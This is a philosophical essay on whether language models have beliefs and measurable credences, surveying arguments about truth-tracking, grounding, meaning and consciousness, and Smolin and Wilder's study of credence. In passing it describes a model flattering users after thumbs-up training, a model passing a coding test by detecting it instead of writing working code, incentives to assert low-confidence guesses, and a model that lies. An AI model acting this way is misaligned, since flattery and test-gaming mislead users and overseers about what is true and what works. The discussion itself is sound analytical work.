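The chatbots that people use have been through post-training as well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models do not generally have beliefs, but that fine-tuned ones might. People who rate a model's answers can reward it for being truthful as well as helpful or concise. Tracking the truth can then become part of the function of the model's internal states. Chalmers replies similarly to the objection that models don't value truth. Like Levinstein and Herrmann, he adds that predicting text very well may itself require mostly true beliefs. He accepts that training rewards truth imperfectly, so models could still be very unreliable.

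Hofweber and colleagues think that a model might also acquire the aim of truth if its developers chose the training texts for being true, but not if the texts just happened to be true. Cappelen and Dever don't think developers have to choose texts this way. Millions of people wrote the texts on the internet, mostly intending to say something true, and Cappelen and Dever argue that these intentions gave the model the same aim. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, they compare training with natural selection, and they see no good reason to deny that training can create aims if selection can.

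This comparison supports the claim that a model can have aims, but not the claim that it aims at truth. The members of the flat-earth forum are also trying to say something true, and in pre-training a model scores well by matching their sentences, just as it does by matching a chemist's. Much of the text is true because its writers were trying to say true things, but the model's score depends on matching the text whether it is true or not.

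Human ratings have a similar weakness. Hofweber and colleagues admit that ratings may reflect what the rater believes rather than what is true. For example, if a rater wrongly thinks that people lose most of their body heat through their heads and marks down a model for correcting her, the training rewards agreement with her mistake. Developers can reduce this problem by employing experts or letting raters look things up.

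Ratings from ordinary users are riskier, because people may prefer an answer that flatters them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who says that the norm for a language model's outputs is "plausibility not truth". They reply that people are also biased and irrational, and we still think that people aim at truth. But Borg's point is about what counts as success for a model, not how often it goes wrong, and a pleasing falsehood counts as success if developers reward the model for pleasing its users.

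Rewards like this weaken the claim that post-training makes truth the aim of a model's internal states, but they don't show that a model has lost track of the truth. A waiter who earns tips by praising whatever his customers order may still know that the fish is bad. Similarly, a model could learn to tell users what they want to hear while keeping accurate information about the subject from its earlier training. It might even use that information to make its flattery more convincing.

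For some questions, developers can use a program instead of anyone's opinion to judge a model's answer. The program can check a sum or run code to see whether it works, and the model gets its reward only if the answer passes. Chalmers notes that reinforcement learning on models' reasoning has made them increasingly good at mathematics. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained on reasoning problems with automatic checks of the answer and its format. During training, the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

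These rewards make the post-training reply stronger. A model asked to multiply 17 by 24 is rewarded only for answering 408, however many people would give a different answer. A sceptic could object that the model's states still function only to satisfy the checker, but he could say something similar about Maria, whose eyes connect her to the world only through the light that reaches them. Hofweber and colleagues point out that perception raises the same problem, since we could ask whether it connects us to the truth or only to appearances.

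Automatic checks cover only part of what a model talks about. A program can't check most claims about history or whether a bridge is open, and it is unclear whether a model that learns to get sums right also becomes more sensitive to truth elsewhere. Checks can also be badly designed. For example, a model might pass a coding test by detecting the test and returning the expected result instead of writing a program that works.

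Scoring matters too. Suppose a checker gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a credence of only 0.1 in its best guess will still do better to state it than to admit ignorance. If a wrong answer costs a point, the expected score for answering with credence *p* is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

so the model should answer only if *p* is above 0.5. The same credence leads to a confident answer under one rule and to "I don't know" under the other. A reward for correct answers can therefore encourage a model to find the truth and also to assert things that it has little confidence in.

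### Does an answer's origin explain it away?

The argument from imitation is that training already explains why the model talks as if it had beliefs. It doesn't depend on what the model's states are for. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss arguments of this kind, which try to debunk the evidence for a mental state by pointing to where the behaviour came from. They say that for such an argument to work, the debunking explanation must compete with the explanation in terms of mental states, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must also be the better of the two.

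The two explanations are often compatible. Maria's neurons exchange chemicals while she thinks about dinner, and a planner that multiplies matrices and predicts tokens may also believe that the bridge is closed. Cappelen and Dever compare calling a model "just" autocomplete to calling a hundred-dollar bill just dyed linen and cotton, which describes the material correctly but leaves out that the bill is worth a hundred dollars.

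Grzankowski and colleagues add that "predicting the next token" describes many different tasks. One is to complete the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". This is also a logic problem, so a model might learn to reason as part of learning to predict. The example has the same limit as the laboratory report. It shows that training for prediction can lead a model to reason, but not that it will, since another of those tasks is to continue a post by someone who reasons badly.

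The second condition is also hard to meet. An explanation that mentions only prediction is simpler because it doesn't add beliefs, but it is too general to explain much. "It is predicting tokens" is true both of a planner that sends vans around the closed bridge and of one that sends them across it. Attributing to the planner a belief that the bridge is closed helps us predict the detour.

A sceptic could make a more specific claim, such as that the planner has learned to repeat closure notices and does nothing else with them. This does compete with the claim that the planner believes what the notice says, and it leads to different predictions. For example, the planner should repeat the notice and then send a van across the bridge. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the facts about training are consistent with both this kind of shallow pattern-matching and a more general ability. The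 sceptic would have to show that his explanation fits the planner's behaviour better, and he can't show that just by describing how the developers trained it.

These arguments still have some force against reports of conscious experience. Human writing is full of descriptions of pain, so a model that has learned to imitate it could output "My head hurts" without feeling anything. Grzankowski and colleagues find it plausible that training completely explains such reports and does compete with the explanation that the model is conscious. For the same reason, the output "I firmly believe that the bridge is closed" is weak evidence that a model believes the bridge is closed. Imitation is a less convincing explanation if the model plans a sensible route for a van that must make five deliveries by noon without using the bridge, and no one has ever written that route down.

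Other debunking arguments rule out a mental state because a system has the wrong history, whatever the system does. For example, Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's text can't reflect any representation of its reader's mind, because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models may well learn about people's minds from text, and especially from post-training, where the reward depends on what people prefer. They also doubt that anyone yet knows enough about the mind to say which histories it requires.

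Hofweber and colleagues' argument is open to the same challenge, because it depends on the premise that a belief must come from training or evolution that selected it for truth. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. The copy would walk into his house and seem to write philosophy. Davidson thought it would have no thoughts, because it lacked the right history, but many philosophers find that hard to accept. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as the planner's, the two planners would send every van the same way. A theory on which only one of them has beliefs might be right about the word "belief", but the distinction wouldn't help an engineer predict what either planner will do.

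### Separating truth from what people write

If the training objective doesn't determine what a model learned, researchers need evidence from the model itself. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that large models are strongly sensitive to whether a statement is true, and that changing the relevant activations reliably changes what the models do. This fits the view that models track the truth. But other properties can coincide with truth on settled facts, and Levinstein and Herrmann list "commonly believed" as one of them.

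Researchers therefore need cases where the truth differs from common belief. Famous misconceptions are less useful because a model could get them right by repeating published corrections. Many people think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, for instance, but many websites say that it isn't. An obscure mistake would be better. For example, a hundred websites might have copied the wrong birth year for a minor composer, while a school register and a letter from his mother, both in the training data, imply the right one. A model that gave the right year would be doing more than repeating the most common claim.

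Researchers can also ask about things that no one has written down. A chemist could ask the model what colour will result from mixing two compounds that have never been combined, then mix them and check. One success might be luck, but success across many new reactions would show that the model had learned something about chemicals, not only what chemists have already written. A chemist's own predictions also draw on what she has read, so it doesn't matter that the model learned its chemistry from text.

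A similar test works for information a model gets during a conversation. Suppose the planner finds a dozen posts saying the bridge is open, all copied from the same old web page, and a traffic counter that has recorded no vehicles on the bridge for two days. If the planner goes by how many posts make a claim, it will send the van across. If it is trying to work out whether the bridge is open, it should notice that the posts share a source and give more weight to the counter. To check that it doesn't just trust counters, a tester could add a report that this one is broken.

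Researchers could use the flat-earth forum example to test a model's internal states. Suppose they find a state that seems to represent the earth as round. They could first check whether it is still present while the model continues a forum member's post, even though the next word will be "flat". Then they could change the state so that it represents the earth as flat. If the model had been using the state as a fact about the world, its answers about flight times and eclipses should change, while the opinions it gives to the forum member should stay much the same. If the only effect is to make the word "flat" more likely than "round", the state was probably tracking what people write.

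## The objection that a text-only design rules out belief

Some philosophers think that a language model can't believe anything because it only takes in text and produces more of it. Even if the model has a state that tracks the shape of the earth, it can't watch a ship disappear below the horizon. Their objection is to the model's design, so it would stand even if training had made truth the model's aim.

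### Checking claims against the world

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers three prompts. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model gives "Neil Armstrong". After an unfinished sentence about where Frodo Baggins went once the ring was destroyed, it gives "the Shire", and after "Twinkle twinkle" it gives "little star". To us, the first answer is a fact about the world, the second is a fact about a novel, and the third is how the rhyme goes. The model produces all three in the same way, as likely continuations of the text.

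Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words don't make a claim. He is right about the difference, but a model could have both kinds of knowledge. If it tells one tourist where to see Armstrong's spacesuit and tells another that Frodo never existed, it is somehow distinguishing fact from fiction.

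Shanahan denies that a bare model, meaning the network without any software around it, has beliefs, mainly because it has nothing outside text to check its words against. People can check a claim by looking for themselves, asking someone who knows, or debating it with others. He holds that a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can generally update them in light of evidence from that world.

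A bare model trained before a bridge closed will go on treating the bridge as open. But if Maria were locked in a windowless cell, she could not check on her restaurant, and she would still believe it was open. Shanahan can reply that his condition concerns a general ability to check, which Maria would keep in the cell and use if someone let her out, but which a bare model lacks.

His argument is partly about the word "belief". When he asks whether a system "really" believes something, he means whether we would still want to use the word once we knew how the system worked. But researchers can also test whether a system is able to update on evidence, and a larger system may have this ability even if the bare model inside it does not.

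### Search, cameras and tools

Shanahan did not credit any system of the time with beliefs in the full sense. He thought that adding software to manage a conversation made no relevant difference to whether a system had beliefs. He found talk of belief more compelling for a system that regularly consulted a source such as Wikipedia and edited its model to match, though he stressed how different it would still be from a person. He came closest to making an exception when he said that talk of belief would be "less problematic" for an imaginary system that describes an image, checks its descriptions, perhaps by asking a person, and retrains itself not to repeat the false ones.

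Many current systems do some of this. When a coding agent tests its program, the result comes from the computer and can contradict the model's prediction. The route planner that gives more weight to a traffic counter than to a dozen copied posts also responds to outside evidence. These systems seem to meet the testable part of Shanahan's condition, at least for programs and bridges.

The philosopher Grace Helton, whose argument Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, holds that you believe something only if you ought to give it up when you meet strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do so only if you can. A language model might seem unable to give up a belief, because its weights usually stay fixed during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still change its activations. So Helton's argument might rule out dispositional beliefs stored in the weights, but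 it would allow occurrent ones.

A camera or a search tool can support belief only if the model uses it properly. Shanahan worries that a model might report a dog in a picture because it has detected a kennel. A tester can check this by showing the model an empty kennel and then a dog on a beach. If a model plans routes with a search tool, she can make the tool return news of an unexpected bridge closure and see whether the model changes its route.

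Shanahan also says that talk about belief applies most naturally to humans, because we share an evolutionary history and a way of life. No camera or search tool could give a model that shared background. Its absence is a reason to be careful with the word "belief", but strictly requiring it would also exclude Chalmers's Martians.

### The octopus

A critic could also say that search results and error messages are only more text. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form, the marks that make up written language, has no way to learn what the marks mean.

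Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands, but it notices which words tend to go together, and eventually it can imitate one of the islanders in small talk. Then the other islander invents a catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will be lost, because it doesn't know what a catapult is or how one would work. They argue that a language model is in the same position.

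Researchers can test the prediction this makes. They could describe a newly invented device, such as a plank balanced on a log with a coconut at one end, to a model trained only on text, and ask whether the coconut will fly further if someone moves the log. The model may do much better than the octopus, which has read only small talk, because its training text includes physics textbooks. If it does, Bender and Koller could still say that it doesn't understand its own answer, but that would be a claim about what counts as understanding rather than a prediction about what the model can do.

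Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus can represent. But they point out that it could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, just as scientists have formed hypotheses about things too small to see. For example, it might work out that there are two equally common kinds of day on the island, and that one islander mentions his boots on 80% of days of the first kind and 10% of days of the second. When he next mentions them, the octopus can calculate

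P(first kind | "boots") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

and predict that he will soon complain about his leaking roof.

There is evidence that networks can do something similar. In an experiment described by Goldstein and Levinstein, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of symbols produced by processes with hidden states. The transformers' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. This shows that a network can represent a cause it never observes directly. But the octopus can't learn from its calculation that days of the first kind are *wet*.

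### Learning about colour from text

It could learn more by working out how the two kinds of day relate to everything else. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on whether models learn such relations without senses. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, the names of some reddish colours with their RGB codes, which record how much red, green and blue light each contains. GPT-3 could then match the names of blues to their codes. Gurnee and Tegmark read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 models, and the results closely matched real geography and history.

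A model can learn from text how colours or cities are related, but this structure alone doesn't determine what a state represents. The octopus's two kinds of day might be wet and dry days, or days when the islander fishes and days when he stays at home.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for a system itself, and not just for the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. One answer is that symbols need the right causal connection to things in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models have an indirect one, because cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's activations. They add that representation doesn't always require a direct connection. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm without being caused by it, since a fall in air pressure causes both.

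A causal connection alone isn't enough for grounding. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) point out in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, most effects don't represent their causes. A state in the model would be a much better candidate for representing rain if texts about rain produced it, it was related in the right way to the model's states for roofs and boots, and the model used it to advise someone to take an umbrella.

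Researchers can test whether a model has a state like this, but not whether a connection through other people's writing is enough to make the state *about* rain, because that depends on which theory of representation is right. The objection also applies only to models that learn from text alone. Goldstein and Levinstein note that many models now process pictures and words together, which gives them some of the sensory contact that solving Harnad's problem seems to require.

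### Borrowing a name

People also use words for things they have never encountered. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes Luke, who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke has said something false *about Peano*, even though everything he thinks he knows about Peano fits Gödel better. Luke's word refers to Peano because it comes from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

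If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the same sentence, the trail would not be about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on text about Peano may be more like Luke than like the ants, because the history of that text leads back to Peano. Neither Luke nor the model needs to know that history for their words to be about him.

This depends on whether the model counts as part of the community. Luke counts partly because he intends, at least implicitly, to use the name as others use it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have this intention, and claim only to have removed one objection. But they warn against demanding more of a model than we do of a child, who can refer to things without being able to say anything about reference or communities.

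Their conclusion is about words. Even if the word "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, the model may not believe anything about him. But if the word does refer to him, a model can produce words about Peano without having met him or anyone else.

### Does meaning require an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that intentions are exactly what models lack. Their argument is:

1. An expression means something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
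2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally assume she means a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, the meaning of "bat" depended on what Sita intended and not on how her listeners would interpret it.

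Most words are less ambiguous than "bat", but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that any word could have had a different meaning. A word's meaning depends on conventions, and a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but means footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the necessary intentions to be implicit. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she says "bat".

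Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise partly by describing how models process text. The software that cuts text into tokens gives the letters "bat" the same code whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The model learns only which tokens tend to go together, and the same design could be used on proteins instead of text. They conclude that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about tokens.

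The point about "bat" is true only of the first step, because the network's layers then adjust each token's numbers to fit its context. "Bat" can end up with different numbers after a sentence about caves than after one about baseball. Researchers could swap one set of numbers for the other and see whether the model goes on to write about wings or home runs. If the swap changed the text as expected, the model would have something that does part of what Sita's concept does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the model's version is still about tokens and not bats, but that reply would rely on the grounding objection again.

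The point about proteins is also weak. A network trained on language may have learned something about what the words mean, even though a network with the same design can learn about proteins instead.

Many philosophers would accept some version of the first premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Saul Kripke, who said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are not talking about the emperor when you use it. So Mandelkern and Linzen can't avoid the question of intentions, though their argument may only require speakers to have very simple ones.

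Even if the argument succeeded, models could still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who recites French sentences by sound, without knowing the language, still has beliefs and desires. The planner's belief about the bridge could also show in where it sends a van, whatever its sentences mean. The argument can't provide independent evidence against belief, since its second premise already says that models lack the relevant attitudes. Experiments like the one with "bat" provide evidence about the second premise, because it claims that models lack a capacity, whereas the first is about what "meaning" requires.

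Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. On their view, users pretend, often without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote the text, and choose the interpretation most useful to them.

### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. It holds that a model's text gets its meaning from human authors, and that the model needs no beliefs of its own. Similarly, a photocopy of a book has meaning because the book's author meant something, even though the photocopier has no intentions.

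Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain many of these. They start with a very simple language model, which chooses each word based on how often that word followed the previous few words in the training text. This model might join "The bridge is closed" to "closed on Mondays" and produce "The bridge is closed on Mondays." The sentence is new, but its words and grammar come from people who used them meaningfully.

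New names are harder to explain. Suppose a driver tells the route planner about an unmarked gap between two warehouses, just wide enough for a van. The planner labels it "the Needle" and later directs another driver to "take the Needle". The word is old, but no author had used it for this gap, so the planner can't have copied the reference from one.

A defender of the library view could say that the name is short for a description the driver gave, or that it refers to the gap only because the drivers adopt it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that handling such cases complicates the view so much that little reason remains to hold it. Supposing that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions is simpler and predicts more. In the case of the Needle, we could suppose that the planner wanted a short name for the gap and expected the drivers to understand it.

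Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a different problem for the comparison with a copier. They imagine people writing exactly the same texts in a language whose words meant something wildly different. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that its outputs don't depend on what the words mean. But it is hard to see how people could write the same texts in that case. If "bridge" meant soup, people would not keep writing that vans had driven across one. The texts could stay the same if those people lived in a world with the same structure as ours, such as Twin Earth, but then Maria's twin would also think and speak just as Maria does.

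Lederman and Mahowald's argument for belief depends on interpretationism, but a reader doesn't have to be sure that interpretationism is true. Suppose her credence in it is 0.4. If it is true, she thinks the new names raise the probability that models have beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8. If it is false, she puts the probability at 0.1 either way. As long as the new names don't change her credence in interpretationism itself, her credence that models have beliefs rises from

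0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

to

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

Researchers can test the claim that models only pass on existing text. For example, they can check whether the planner keeps using "the Needle" for the same gap, works out that a wider lorry won't fit through it, and stops recommending it when someone builds a wall across it. If it did all this, a defender of the library view could still say that only the drivers refer to the gap, but the disagreement would then be mostly about the word "refer".

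### Does a believer have to be conscious?

Some philosophers think all these replies leave out what makes Maria's belief about rain a belief about *rain*. She has felt rain, and her experience presents the world to her as being a certain way. On this view, a page of text or a pattern of activations is about something only because a conscious being interprets it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention theories that base representation on experience but set them aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have such experiences.

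The philosopher John Searle also argued that belief is linked to consciousness. If Maria has never heard of H₂O, she can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although the two are the same substance. Searle thought that facts about her neurons and behaviour could not settle which she wanted, and that the difference existed only from her conscious point of view. He concluded that an unconscious state can be a belief or desire only if it could in principle become conscious.

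The usual reply is that we attribute beliefs to people who aren't conscious of them, as with Maria's belief about Mondays while she sleeps. We also say that people act on prejudices they don't know they have. These examples refute the claim that a belief must be conscious whenever someone holds it, but they don't refute Searle, or Smithies's view that a believer must be *disposed* to feel conviction, because Maria would feel sure about Mondays if someone woke her and asked.

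Defenders of unconscious belief need a harder case. Imagine that after an injury Maria never feels convinced of anything again, but still plans her evenings around the restaurant's opening hours and tells her friends when to meet her there. Most people would probably say that she still believes it is open. But she still sees and hears, so the example suggests only that belief doesn't require a feeling of conviction. To show that belief doesn't require any experience, we would need a system that has beliefs but no experience, and the two sides disagree about whether such a system is possible.

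Much of this dispute is about the word "belief", and the two sides can use Schwitzgebel's term belief\* to describe what they agree on. Whether the planner feels anything is a factual question, but there is no accepted test for it.

The claim would be easier to test if it were about abilities, for example that no system without conscious experience could plan flexibly or revise its views when the evidence changed. If a model did both, either it would be conscious or the claim would be false. We could not tell which without another way to find out whether the model was conscious.

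## Whether one degree of belief predicts what a model says and does

Suppose the route planner has a credence of 0.6 that the bridge is closed. It should answer 0.6 when a driver asks how likely a closure is, accept a bet at even odds that the bridge is closed, and send a van on a detour if the detour is short. If one number predicted these responses and the planner's answers to new questions, talking about the planner's degree of belief would be useful whether or not the planner is conscious. To look for such a number, researchers need a way to measure it.

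### Three ways to measure a credence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three methods that researchers use, and illustrates them with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

- *Asking*: the researcher asks the model how confident it is. If it answers "75%", she records a credence of 0.75.
- *Sampling*: she asks who directed the film 100 times. If 95 answers name Fincher, she records 0.95. If only 40 do, and the others name Quentin Tarantino or Sofia Coppola, she records 0.4.
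- *Reading next-token probabilities*: she asks whether the claim is true or false, and looks up the probability that the network gives to "True" as the next token.

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give different results. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in two early models, GPT-Instruct and ChatGPT. On unfamiliar questions, confidence measured from token probabilities fell very low, as it should have, but the confidence the models stated in words was still too high.

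A user's settings can also change the result. The network first gives each token a raw score, and software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, *T*:

P(token) = e^(score/*T*) / (the sum of e^(score/*T*) over all tokens)

Suppose only "Yes" and "No" have any real chance of being chosen, and the score for "Yes" is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" gets a probability of 0.73. At 0.5 it gets 0.88, and at 2 it gets 0.62. A user who changes the temperature therefore changes the supposed credence without changing anything the model learned. Another common setting limits the choice to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability. If that total is 0.7 and the temperature is 1, "Yes" reaches it alone, so the model will say "Yes" every time.

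Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid these distortions by using the same temperature as in training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. A harder problem is that nobody has explained why the share of "yes" answers should match a model's credence. If Maria is 90% sure the restaurant is open, she doesn't tell one friend in ten it is closed.

### From "yes" to a credence

Researchers also need a rule for turning token probabilities into a credence. The probability of "Yes" alone is too low, because the model might also agree by saying "sure" or "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing is better, but the model also gives some probability to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke", so the probabilities of agreement and disagreement add up to less than 1.

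Hofweber and colleagues, in the November 2025 version of their paper, solve this by ignoring everything except agreement and disagreement. They look at how the model would continue after "Is it the case that *p*?" and define

credence(*p*) = assent(*p*) / (assent(*p*) + dissent(*p*))

where assent(*p*) is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing and dissent(*p*) is the total for disagreeing. Suppose the planner gives 0.40 to "yes", 0.14 to other ways of agreeing, 0.06 to "no", and the remaining 0.40 to replies such as "I cannot discuss road conditions". Its credence is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.9.

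Keeling and Street had already objected that this kind of rule leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and that there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies on purpose. They think a model's hedging ought to match its credence, which we could not check if the hedges helped to define the credence. This is a good reason, but it makes the measure fragile when a model mostly hedges. If the planner gives 0.94 to "unsure", 0.05 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no", the rule gives it a credence of 0.83.

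Another problem is that a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and Keeling and Street see no good reason to prefer one question. Hofweber and colleagues discuss a similar mismatch, in which a model agrees with "not *p*" more or less strongly than it disagrees with *p*. They count this against the model's rationality rather than their definition, since a believer can be incoherent. They could say the same about rewording. They also accept that their definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

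Keeling and Street concluded in July 2024 that language models plausibly had credences, or degrees of belief, but that the evidence was inconclusive. A model that moves through a simulated building by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describes the layout, might have degrees of confidence about where things are. It might instead have learned patterns in language that are enough to produce the description. Keeling and Street also thought that even if models had credences, the numbers researchers reported for them might generally be wrong.

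### When a model ought to be coherent

A model's contradictions count against it only if it ought to avoid them. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. Someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because standards of rationality don't apply to it. They consider base models arational too. Because a base model's training texts contradict each other, it might give both a claim and its negation a credence above 0.5 and still be doing what it should.

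They think this changes when developers train a model to be truthful, because incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be. Suppose the planner has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is closed and 0.6 that it is not closed. Under the Brier score, the squared penalty described earlier, its total penalty is

0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if the bridge is closed

0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if the bridge is open

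If it changed its credences to 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, the penalty would fall in both cases, to about 0.41 and 0.61. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the world is like.

When a chatbot contradicts itself, it is still hard to tell whether it is failing to meet the standard of coherence or reproducing contradictions in the texts it first learned from. To separate these explanations, Hase, Hofweber and others trained a model from scratch on partly artificial texts in which they controlled the amount of contradiction. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities followed the amount of contradiction in the texts, and they take this as a sign that standards of rationality have some effect on models. However, existing methods for changing the model's beliefs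 fell far short of what an ideal reasoner would do.

### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (September 2026) don't assume that any one answer gives a model's credence. They treat every answer as a noisy reading of a hidden number, *z*, and test whether a single value of *z* for each case can predict all the answers. They tried this with nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

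- *Kidney disease*: the model reads the profile of a real patient from an American health survey, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes, and judges whether he has chronic kidney disease.
- *Werewolf*: in this game, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model reads the transcript of a game between AI models, sees only what one player could see, and judges whether another player is a werewolf.
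- *Social science*: the model reads about a survey experiment with two conditions and judges whether the average response was higher in the first.

For each case they asked 16 questions. Three were about likelihood, and asked for a number from 0 to 1, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a range of probabilities. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 told the model when to act, in three different ways:

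- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 1/3.
- Decide whether to screen him, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.

These are the same decision to someone who maximises expected points or minimises expected costs. With a credence of *z*, the bet gains on average

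2*z* − (1 − *z*) = 3*z* − 1

which is positive when *z* is above 1/3. Smolin and Wilder also used versions with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

A single number can encode any behaviour if the code is complicated enough, so they had to limit how *z* could relate to the answers. They required the stated probability to equal *z* on average, and the chance of acting to rise smoothly with *z*.

They fitted these relationships for each model on some cases and tested them on others. For each new patient, they estimated *z* from the model's three likelihood answers alone and predicted its 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers.

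### How well the number predicted

The two measures of success were concordance and R². Concordance takes pairs of patients where the model decided to screen one and not the other, and is the share of pairs in which the predictions gave the screened patient the higher chance of being screened. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in a model's answers that the predictions account for.

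For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and R² was between 60% and 90%. These models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed value of *z*. Less capable models had much lower concordance and R². Their chance of acting still rose with *z*, but the relationship was weak and noisy. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

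These tests used new patients but familiar questions, so the researchers had already seen how each model tended to answer each one. For a harder test, they fitted the relationships on two of the three ways of describing a decision and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, R² stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, and the equivalent of concordance for yes-or-no answers was close to 1, but the weaker models became much harder to predict. Someone who had seen a strong model make decisions only about kidneys and survey experiments could use some of its answers about a game of Werewolf to predict whether it would take a bet on that game. The predictions were less accurate when Werewolf was the new domain and the researchers estimated *z* from the likelihood answers alone.

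Transfer of this kind is hard to explain if a model has learned a separate habit for each type of question. It also addresses part of Keeling and Street's worry that we need a reason to think a model's reports indicate its credence, because Smolin and Wilder checked how well the reports predict what else the model says and does. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. In weak models, it was a much poorer guide. So asking a strong model for a probability works well, at least on questions like these, where it has no evident reason to mislead.

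### Acting on a credence of 0.6

For the transfer tests, Smolin and Wilder used one formula for every decision. It relies on the logit, which turns a probability into a number that can be positive or negative:

logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The formula is

logit P(act) = *a* + *b* [logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)]

where *t* is the threshold in the instructions, *b* is how strongly the model responds to the gap between its credence and the threshold, and *a* is any general tendency to act or hold back.

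Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that a patient has kidney disease, and its instructions are to screen him if the probability is at least 1/3. Logit(0.6) is 0.41 and logit(1/3) is −0.69, so the gap is 1.10. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 3, then

logit P(act) = 3 × 1.10 = 3.30, so P(act) ≈ 0.96

If *b* is only 0.5, then

logit P(act) = 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.55, so P(act) ≈ 0.63

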